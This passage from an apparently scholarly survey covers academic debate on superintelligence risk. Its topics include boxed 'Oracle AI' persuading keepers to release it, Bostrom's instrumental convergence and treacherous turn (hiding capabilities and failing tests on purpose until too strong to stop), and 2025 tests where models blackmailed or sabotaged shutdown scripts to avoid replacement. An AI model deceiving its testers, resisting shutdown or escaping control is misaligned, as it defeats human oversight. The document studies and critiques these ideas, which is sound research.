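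Contributors to the book chose their own theses, and those who saw catastrophe as the main issue could devote whole chapters to it. Muehlhauser wrote two, one with Salamon and one with Louie Helm. Critics' replies were printed after the chapters but were short. Hanson had two pages to answer a chapter of 26. There was some refereeing, since Muehlhauser and Salamon thank anonymous reviewers. But Springer published the volume in its Frontiers Collection, a series meant to be accessible to scientifically literate non-specialists, so it did not have to satisfy the referees of a specialist journal. On the book's website, Eden and colleagues quote Terry Winograd, a well-known computer scientist at Stanford, praising the pairing of articles with responses and recommending the book to AI researchers.

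Eight of the journal's 28 commentators also wrote for the book, including Hanson, Goertzel, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and Selmer Bringsjord. Another of the eight, Steinhart, was also one of the book's editors.

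## The 2011 Thessaloniki conference and its proceedings

The first PT-AI conference, held on 3 and 4 October 2011 at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece, covered the philosophy of AI in general, whereas the editors of the two singularity collections had asked every contributor about the same subject. Müller, who taught philosophy at the college, wanted to set the field's agenda for the coming years, so papers on catastrophe competed with papers on minds, bodies and the limits of computation.

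PT-AI's *Call for Papers* (2011) asked for anonymous abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words on any aspect of the philosophy and theory of AI. It listed many approaches, from neural networks to behavioural robotics, and put ethics near the end, but did not mention superintelligence. It named three keynote speakers and ten invited speakers, including Bostrom, who was also on the 30-member programme committee.

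Müller (2011), in *Report for "The Reasoner"*, counts 52 speakers "after a rigorous double blind reviewing procedure". There were in fact 52 talks, a few people having given two, and the review can hardly have covered the 13 speakers whom the call had already named. Bostrom's place on the programme therefore shows what interested Müller. The talks by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, are better evidence of what referees would accept. Between them, they gave three of the 39 talks in the ordinary sessions. Müller does not give a rejection rate, so it is hard to know how strict the referees were.

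### Four talks out of 52

The titles and abstracts in PT-AI's *Program* (2011) divide roughly as follows:

| Main subject | Talks | Speakers include |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment, and how minds depend on their surroundings | 14 | Pfeifer, Sloman, Ziemke |
| Consciousness, meaning and whether machines have minds | 12 | O'Regan, Chrisley, Scheutz |
| Computation, logic and Turing | 11 | Shagrir, Bokulich, Miłkowski |
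| Superintelligence, the singularity or catastrophic risk | 4 | Bostrom, Armstrong, Yampolskiy (twice) |
| Other subjects | 11 | Dreyfus, Moor, Sandberg |

The first three groups are hard to separate, so their total of 37 is more reliable than the separate figures. One could add two talks to the four on risk, since Hubert Dreyfus discussed the singularity, though to reject it, and Anders Sandberg of FHI asked whether whole brain emulation is feasible. Most other speakers had different concerns. David Davenport's abstract mentions machines able to wipe out humanity, but as one of the "science fiction favourites", before turning to how anyone could build AI in the first place.

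### Two camps

Müller thought the field was divided into two camps. The first holds that intelligence requires certain mental properties, asks whether and how an artificial system could have them, and treats AI and cognitive science as two aspects of one subject. The second tries to produce more intelligent behaviour without aiming for mental properties, and sees only a loose connection between the two subjects. Most of the discussion in Thessaloniki belonged to the first camp, although Müller noted that the second dominates technical AI meetings. He put Bostrom, Aaron Sloman and Matthias Scheutz in the second camp. He put the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, whose keynote was about how a body contributes to intelligence, in both.

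The first camp considers superintelligence a premature topic. If a machine must understand or feel something to count as intelligent, philosophers have to settle whether it can do so before they worry about it becoming more intelligent than people. The second camp considers a machine intelligent if it performs well. Such a machine could plan, persuade and gather resources without any inner life, and people would still need some way to keep it from acting against their interests, which is the control problem that Bostrom discussed in his talk. Chalmers had measured intelligence by behaviour for much the same reason.

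The programme has no abstract for Bostrom's talk but has a long one for Armstrong's, which was on the same problem. Armstrong discussed an "Oracle AI", a system isolated from the physical world and used only to answer questions. He argued that on reasonable assumptions it would be barely safer than an unrestricted AI, and possibly less safe if the isolation made people overconfident. The Oracle could bribe its keepers with economic or scientific advice, or talk them into releasing it. As evidence, he cited informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI and persuaded people to let him out using only typed messages. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five trials. This shows that some people can be persuaded, but five unpublished conversations are limited evidence.

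Armstrong divided the possible precautions into three kinds:

- Capability control limits what the system can do and know.
- Motivational control gives it goals that people would want it to have.
- Checks and balances are ways to catch dangerous behaviour before it is too late.

He thought motivational control had the most potential, but he saw a tension in it. If engineers write the system's goal as an explicit formula, they may be able to check that the system follows the formula, but not that following it leads to good results. If they train a neural network instead, the results will probably be good if the network has learned what its trainers intended, but that is much harder to check.

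### The first step and the last step

Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had criticised AI since the 1960s. In his keynote he warned of the "first step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to infer from an early success that continuing in the same way will reach the goal. Climbing a hill, for example, gives no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. In the printed version Dreyfus went further and claimed that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. He considered the wait for the singularity a religious hope of escaping death.

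James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College and one of the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses*, gave the last keynote, on robots and ethics. He described a "last step fallacy", the argument that nobody should take the first step towards robot ethics because nobody knows whether fully responsible artificial agents will ever exist. His point is compatible with Dreyfus's point that an early success does not guarantee the final one.

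Moor's point also helps people who want to study superintelligence before knowing whether it will arrive, though less than it helps robot ethicists. A rule that makes a hospital robot behave better is useful even if no robot ever becomes a responsible agent. Work on controlling a superintelligence may be worth little if superintelligence never comes or comes in an unexpected form. Its defenders therefore also have to argue that the danger is likely or large enough to justify the work.

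In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom answered the general complaint about failed forecasts. He wrote that although some people had predicted AI too early, it does not follow that AI is impossible or will never be developed. Early researchers had underestimated the difficulties, but that leaves open how large the remaining ones are. This reply is correct, but rebutting a bad argument against AI does not supply a good one for it. The reply is also compatible with Dreyfus's warning, though not with his claim that there had been no progress.

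The record of failed forecasts also represents a narrower range of people than it seems to. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one collection came from a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, the earliest AI scientists, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Open Philanthropy also calls Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of AI's early years. But in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

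By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results contradict Dreyfus's claim about progress, at least if intelligence means capability, as it does in Müller's second camp. His explanation of why the early programs would fail has proved more accurate. He thought the problem was their dependence on features, rules and representations that researchers tried to specify, and the systems that succeeded are neural networks that learn from data.

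The first step fallacy is still a fallacy, so the successes of 2026 do not by themselves prove that machines will surpass people in virtually every domain or that an intelligence explosion will follow. But anyone who cited the fallacy in 2011 as a reason to expect no great advance would have been badly wrong.

### A journal issue and a book

Müller divided the papers between two publications. According to PT-AI, he planned a double issue of *Minds and Machines* for the invited papers. The issue published in May 2012 had five of them, by Dreyfus, Bostrom, Kevin O'Regan, Oron Shagrir, and Antoni Gomila with two co-authors. Müller says in his introduction that machines surpassing human intelligence play a central role in two of them, Dreyfus's and Bostrom's. Bostrom's paper was about how an agent's intelligence relates to its goals.

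Thirty of the 39 talks from the ordinary sessions became chapters in a 415-page Springer book, which came out in September 2012 with a 2013 copyright date. Müller (2012), in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the referees reviewed the long abstracts blind and then reviewed the full papers. Eight chapters are in the part on computation and method, 15 in the part on cognition and seven in the part on ethics and society. The ethics and society part includes all three ordinary talks on risk, which fill 38 pages.

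### Yampolskiy against machine ethics

Yampolskiy wrote two of those three chapters. The longer one is *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012). The "paradox" is that people fear superintelligent machines will be too stupid to have common sense. A machine ordered to make everyone happy might surgically fix smiles on people's faces, or kill everyone so that no one is unhappy. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a machine could understand exactly what people meant by the order and still not have the goal of doing it.

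The rest of the chapter surveys proposed remedies, including a ban on faster processors, confinement, laws for robots, and machines that love humans. The catalogue is useful but not very selective. It includes the Unabomber's terror campaign as an attempt at prevention. Yampolskiy also suggests that machines might need humans because experiments have shown human consciousness affecting random number generators. This claim survived two rounds of review, so the referees seem to have been fairly tolerant.

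The shorter chapter, Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, is more original. He argues that letting machines make ethical decisions or giving them rights is misguided, and he proposes a new science of safety engineering instead. *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (Yampolskiy 2013) gives the reasons at more length. He writes that most papers on machine ethics only repeat that machines need ethics and then argue about whether the code should be Kantian, utilitarian or something else. He contends that no code could satisfy all of humanity, because ethical norms are not universal.

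The chapter therefore challenges researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe, even under recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement makes this very difficult because testing one version of a machine provides little evidence about a version it later writes for itself. A proof would have to show that the first version is safe and that it will only create successors for which the same proof holds.

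In the 2013 essay, Yampolskiy also calls for review boards like those in medicine. Experts would decide whether a research proposal concerned a system for a limited domain or might lead to AGI. Proposals that might lead to AGI could lose their funding or be banned, with a possible exception for safety work. One of his reasons is that an AGI might be conscious and able to suffer. That fits badly with his rejection of rights for machines, although he could reply that never building an AGI avoids the problem.

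The proposal still depends on contested ethical judgements. To prove that a machine is safe, someone has to state what counts as harm, to whom, and how much is acceptable for what benefit. People who disagree about ethics will disagree about these things too, and Yampolskiy's own example of the order to make everyone happy shows how badly a simple statement can go wrong. The difficulty is plainer in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a related paper in which Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) want to base the new science on maximising what humans value, which again raises the question of what those values are. Yampolskiy is right, though, that a correct moral code would be no use in a machine that might rewrite it.

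The other weakness is technical. MIRI (2014) pointed out that a system acting on its own in arbitrary domains looks particularly hard to verify, and that verification becomes harder as algorithms become more opaque to human inspection. Large neural networks are opaque in this way. Yampolskiy himself became more pessimistic, arguing in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled.

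### Sandberg on copying a brain

Sandberg's chapter is in the part on cognition and is not about danger, but it matters to the argument because Chalmers had rested his case for human-level AI mainly on brain emulation. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg 2013) presents emulation as a way to copy intelligence without necessarily understanding it. Engineers would need to understand only the brain's parts and their interactions, and would use brute force in place of an understanding of the whole.

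In his conference abstract, Sandberg listed what would have to be true for this to work:

- Everything that matters about a mind depends on the physical brain.
- A computer can calculate what the brain does, at least for the most part.
- People can measure and understand the smallest parts that the model needs. If thought depended on quantum states that nobody can measure, emulation would fail.
- There is a scale below which the details average out.

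He called the last of these scale separation and treated it as the key scientific question. If events at every scale strongly affected events at every other scale, a model that left out anything below a certain size would not work, however powerful the computer. He thought neuroscientists might soon be able to test this.

A subtler problem is that the brain almost certainly has chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow quickly, so a copy's state would soon diverge from the original's. An emulation therefore cannot be used to predict what one person will think next. Sandberg distinguished a simulation, which has similar observable output, from an emulation, which has a similar causal structure. Emulation could also succeed only partly. A copy might behave like a typical human without the memories of the person scanned, or have those memories and still lack a mind.

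Sandberg saw no fundamental obstacle in the science of the time, but he warned that extrapolations of technology and neuroscience are untrustworthy. He also specified which discoveries would count against emulation, which makes his position more careful than the claim that people will eventually copy the brain because it is a machine. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) later estimated that emulation, if feasible, had a significant chance of arriving before 2064. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* still describes emulation at human scale within our lifetime as a monumental task. The powerful AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning, without anyone having copied a human brain.

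## Minds and Machines: Bostrom on intelligence and goals, and Danaher's objection

Bostrom's talk in Thessaloniki was about how to control a superintelligence, while his paper in Müller's issue of *Minds and Machines*, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), was about what goals such a machine would have and what it would do to achieve them. Müller had invited the paper, but Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees in it, so specialists apparently read it. Philosophers were still disputing its two theses in 2026.

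### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom begins, as Yudkowsky had in 2008, by warning readers not to imagine machines as people. Even an alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with human values.

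Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use this skill to pursue any final goal, meaning one it values for its own sake. Bostrom therefore pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, and thinks an agent could in principle exist at "more or less" any point on it.

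The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complex goal, or the processing power for the goal to guide its decisions. A machine that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that the thesis is only about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked.

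An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find out what is right and then do it. Hume's theory of motivation would rule this out, since Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that some desire is always needed. Philosophers dispute this theory, and Bostrom did not want to depend on it. He describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

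- The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever those beliefs motivate it to do.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.
- Its design might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and it might still pursue any goal its designers gave it.

The point about overriding desires is the most convincing, since people often do things they believe are wrong. It is harder to accept that a superintelligence would never acquire moral beliefs that ordinary people have. Bostrom answers that fully understanding a moral truth might take some faculty besides intelligence.

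Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for instance at arranging his life so that every painful operation fell on a Tuesday. Similarly, a machine could be an excellent planner and still have a goal that any fully rational being would reject.

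### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict a machine's behaviour, even if it could have almost any goal. People may know what goal its designers meant to give it and whether those designers were competent. If the machine is a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. If neither approach works, people can look for intermediate goals that would help achieve almost any final goal.

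This last approach leads to the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that achieving certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the idea but avoids his word "drives", which suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without feeling an urge to do so.

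Bostrom discusses five such goals and admits exceptions to each:

| Intermediate goal | Why it usually helps | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may not care what happens to one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | An agent will work for its present goals later only if it still has them | Changing a goal may win other agents' trust, satisfy a wish to become a different kind of agent, or save storage |
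| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and good advisers may make it unnecessary |
| Better technology | The agent gets more of what it values from the same inputs | Developing and learning to use it may cost more than it is worth |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Without advanced technology they may cost too much, and equally powerful rivals may already hold them |

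Some of these exceptions are substantial. An agent can make deals that nobody would otherwise offer it by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify this. It therefore has a reason to change its goals, contrary to the general rule. As an exception on cognitive enhancement, Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

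Bostrom's boldest claim is about the resources available to a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. Such an agent could gradually colonise much of the observable universe by launching one self-replicating space probe, using little more than the resources needed to build it. Even if the agent cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or computers to work out how best to run the planet.

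### Thirty-two paperclips

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a machine with a small, finite goal could still use extra resources after achieving it. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications, then check again, and so on.

As an invented example, suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. When it finishes the last paperclip, it is 99 per cent sure everything is right. Each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

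| Checks made | Probability of success | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | n/a |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

The gain from each further check shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If the agent loses nothing it cares about by checking, another check is always better than stopping, so the agent has a reason to keep acquiring resources for more checks.

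Suppose the agent also cares slightly about saving electricity, and counts each check as a loss of 0.0005. The first two checks are still worth making, but the third would gain only 0.00009, so the agent stops. Bostrom explicitly says that his agent continues only if there is no relevant drawback and no better alternative. A small goal therefore doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, but a small competing concern can be enough to stop the agent.

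### What a catastrophe argument still needs

Together, the two theses imply that an intelligent machine may not have good values, and that even a harmless-sounding goal may lead it to do harm. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it predicted that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

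This establishes a danger, but says little about how likely it is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a fuller argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than systems that have the wrong goals but still look attractive to use.
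4. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over humans in ways that have a large impact.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's theses give some support to the claims that safe systems are hard to build and that unsafe ones will seek power. The other four claims need separate arguments. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tried to supply part of what was missing by arguing that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

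### Müller and Cannon on two senses of intelligence

Müller published Bostrom's paper, but nine years later he and Cannon argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the orthogonality thesis could not support the conclusion people drew from it. They reduce the usual argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each.

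In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Programs that play Go already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, and they endanger nobody because they process only the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to reason about the world beyond its task, as Omohundro's imagined chess computer does when it seeks more computing power. Müller and Cannon regard this as a mark of general intelligence, the kind humans have, but humans can also reflect on their goals and revise them.

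Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, the program can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. But people who say this can call human extinction a "risk" only by the standards of their own ethics. The other is to say that the machine might understand what is right without being motivated to do it. They accept that this is possible, but think it needs a substantial defence.

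That second repair seems stronger than they allow. The thought "I cannot win if I am turned off" matters to a machine whose only goal is to win, whereas "Stabbing people hurts them" matters only to a machine that already cares about people or that morality can motivate by itself. A scholar can understand a religion's dietary laws perfectly without feeling any inclination to follow them. Likewise, AlphaGo+++ could have all the thoughts on the list and act on only some of them.

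To refute the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that moral understanding always motivates strongly enough to change what a superintelligence does. Some philosophers believe something close to this, and András Kornai gave a rationalist argument for a similar view in the 2014 JETAI issue, but Müller and Cannon do not establish it. They are more persuasive about what a real superintelligence would probably be like. Their examples of people revising their goals give reason to doubt that a generally intelligent machine would keep a bizarre goal without examining it. Bostrom's thesis does not remove that doubt, because it is about what is logically possible.

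In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls a related complaint the "wise fool" problem. The complaint is that many arguments depend on a machine being wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against doing so. He adds that even existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so the claim that a superintelligence would not be moved by them needs an argument.

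### Would help, or will pursue?

The critics of 2024 to 2026 mostly attacked the convergence thesis's inference that if something is useful for many goals, many agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, yet he is very unlikely to try to become one. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what it would require, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Thorstad makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

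Thorstad then asks how much power machines would seek. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want permanent control over humanity. A catastrophe would require many machines to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He calls the claim that they would seek this much "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and argues that nobody has adequately supported it.

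Gallow tests the convergence thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and, to reflect the orthogonality thesis, chooses her desires at random. He gives each possible way things could turn out, which he calls a world, a number for how much Sia would like it. On average, no world has a higher value than any other, high and low values are equally likely, and each world's value is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

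Between any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Bostrom's list therefore gets no support from simple choices between, say, acquiring resources and not acquiring them. But when there are more options or several stages, Gallow finds three biases:

- **Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance.** If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. For an act with one certain result, this figure is 1. For an act with four equally likely results, it is √(4 × 1/16), or one half. The more certain act is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.
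- **She tends to keep her desires.** Suppose that Sia can keep her desires and then pick either of two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her pick the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two worlds, while changing them gives her only one. If all three worlds get their values from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
- **She tends to keep her options open.** If she sees ten prizes, one a day, and may take only one, the first is her favourite only one time in ten. She will usually wait.

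Bostrom's list included keeping one's desires. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that keeping options open is different from self-preservation. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Pulling the trigger leads to more possible choices, so if Sia's desires are random, she will often prefer it to certain survival.

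He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He also warns that an outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

The weak point of this model is the random choice of desires, since no engineer designs a machine that way. In an online discussion, Gallow answered that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the thesis, and asked critics which one they would prefer. That is a fair reply to anyone who says that machines will seek power almost whatever they want, but it is less effective against someone who expects training to produce particular kinds of goals, such as ambitious, open-ended ones. That person needs evidence about training,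 which Gallow also recommends.

### A stick of gum

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin objects that Bostrom never explains what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes achieving the goal more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison.

Comparing an action with not doing it does not always show whether the action promotes a goal. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will certainly get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean. If he does not write to the head, he will write to the dean, so writing to the head does not raise his chances, even though it guarantees him the job. Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but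 not compared with writing to the dean.

Applied to resources, this gives Bostrom's claim two readings. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* would promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if a machine has to choose between the two, which will rarely happen if moderate resources are easy to get. A reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be dangerous, but Sharadin argues that many goals do not provide one. For example, if he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar.

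Bostrom's paperclip agent is a partial answer. A machine that wanted only the gum might still find a use for the million dollars, such as paying a guard to stop anyone else from buying the last stick. But the advantage would be so small that almost any drawback or competing concern would outweigh it, as the electricity did in the earlier illustration. Sharadin himself suspects that such reasons would usually be extremely weak. Whether they are dangerous then depends on whether the machine has any other goals.

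### Theorems about power

Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will tend to seek power. In the best-known theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) describe a machine that moves between states and gets a reward in each. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how often each choice comes out best. If one choice leads to more options than another, it comes out best in at least as many shufflings. Shutdown leads to a single state that the machine can never leave, so avoiding shutdown comes out best in most shufflings.

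Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the machine does things like counting sheep. It can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favour going there. So either engineers have an easy way to make machines safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what a machine will do.

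He also argues that shuffling rewards tells us little about any actual machine. A machine that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would lead it to do something else. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture, without an extended argument, for the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at others' expense.

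Defenders of the convergence thesis have conceded part of this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it may be of limited use for prediction because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, are sympathetic to the objection that a machine might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity. They compare such a machine to a state that seeks power but does not destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about people elsewhere.

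Even goal preservation, which Gallow's model supports, is in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that people may well build machines that judge the whole future by their present values, much as humans do. Such a machine would count a later change of goals as a loss before it happened. This objection seems right about machines that plan far ahead, though it makes goal preservation depend on how people design them.

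Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026 provide some direct evidence on convergent goals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms. Models from every company sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaking secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. The non-profit Palisade Research also found in 2025 that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a similar test on a Gemini model, which allowed the shutdown once its instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told only to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds, though its answer doesn't show how it would act.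 Self-preservation can therefore appear in current models without anyone intending it, but it depends heavily on the situation, and none of these tests shows a model seeking anything like control over humanity.

### Danaher and the treacherous turn

Later in 2012, *Minds and Machines* published a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom about controlling an AI that only answers questions. In August 2015 it published Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Danaher taught law in Galway and had written about the philosophy of religion. He was sympathetic to Bostrom and said he wanted to "debug" the argument rather than ridicule it.

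Danaher's target is a passage in *Superintelligence* about a natural safeguard, which is to test a new AI in a closed, simulated environment, often called a "box", and release it only after it has behaved well in many trials. Bostrom argued that an unfriendly but intelligent AI would see that behaving well was the way to get out. It would cooperate until it was too strong to stop and then pursue its real goals. It might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to seem less capable. Bostrom's name for this change in behavior, from cooperating to pursuing its real goals, was the "treacherous turn". The idea adds deliberate deception to the "sinister turn" of the 2012 paper.

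Danaher compares this reply with one in the debate about whether God exists. Some atheists argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Some suffering, such as that of a deer burning to death unseen in a forest, seems to serve no greater good. They infer that it probably serves none, and conclude that God probably does not exist. "Sceptical theists" reply that humans cannot make this inference, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding.

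| Step | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | God exists | A superintelligence could destroy humanity |
| The evidence against it | Some suffering seems pointless | The AI has behaved well in every test |
| The critic's inference | The suffering probably is pointless | The AI probably is safe |
| The believer's reply | God may have reasons that humans cannot grasp | The AI may have plans that humans cannot detect |

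Danaher notes that God is supposed to be perfect and to have created everything, whereas a superintelligence would only be very powerful. He also notes that sceptical theists question whether apparent evil is real, while Bostrom questions whether an AI's apparent goodness is real. But in both cases the believer answers contrary evidence by appealing to the limits of human minds and the superiority of another mind.

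The comparison matters because sceptical theism seems to have unwelcome consequences. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a bleeding child tied to a tree. If, for all she knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good, it is unclear why she should help. Critics say her position leads to moral paralysis. Sceptical theists deny this, and Danaher does not settle the dispute.

He argues that the treacherous turn could have a similar effect on how people deal with AI. If a machine can hide its intelligence, no amount of good or clumsy behaviour shows that it is harmless. A dangerous AI might already exist. Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, might be biding its time. Danaher sees two ways to respond:

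- **The idea is absurd.** Engineers have relied successfully on testing for a long time, and nobody should abandon it because of a bare possibility. Hume pointed out that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and people rightly ignore this in daily life.
- **The idea is right, and Bostrom does not take it far enough.** If people cannot tell whether an AI is safe, they should shut down all AI research now and hope that it is not already too late.

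Danaher does not choose between the two responses, but he suggests that one difference between God and a superintelligence may favour the more alarming one. If God made everything, everything people experience is some evidence of God's intentions. A superintelligence would not have made the world, and testing it in a box provides much weaker evidence of what it intends. Danaher credits an anonymous reviewer with encouraging him to make this point, so refereeing here strengthened the argument for worrying about AI.

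He also considers the reply that AI research should continue because its benefits could be enormous. He answers that the apparent benefits, at least the long-term ones, may be part of the deception.

A better reply is that the treacherous turn undermines testing only for agents that have both a motive to deceive their testers and the ability to do so. Hume's doubt applies to every inference from the past, whereas a bank can have a specific reason to distrust an employee's conduct during announced inspections, and it can respond with unannounced ones. Independent evidence also suggested that Watson was not hiding a superhuman mind, since nobody knew how to build one and Watson's engineers understood broadly how it produced its answers.

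How much a test shows depends on how well a hostile AI could fake a pass. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI is hostile, and that a friendly one always passes. If a hostile AI also always passes, the chance that the new AI is hostile remains 10 per cent after any number of tests. If a hostile AI has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, it has only about an 8 per cent chance of passing 50 independent tests in a row, so after 50 passes the chance that the new AI is hostile is less than 1 per cent.

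So people can keep testing without either ignoring the treacherous turn or stopping all AI research. They can trust tests of weak systems, look for signs of deception before a system becomes good at it, and rely less on behaviour as its abilities grow. This reply works only as long as some test can still detect the machine's deception. Bostrom expected that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that people were monitoring its internal workings too, and would disguise its thoughts. If he was right, the 5 per cent in the illustration would eventually fall to zero, and further tests of that machine would provide no evidence.

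## The 2012 Oxford conference and the 2014 journal issue on risk

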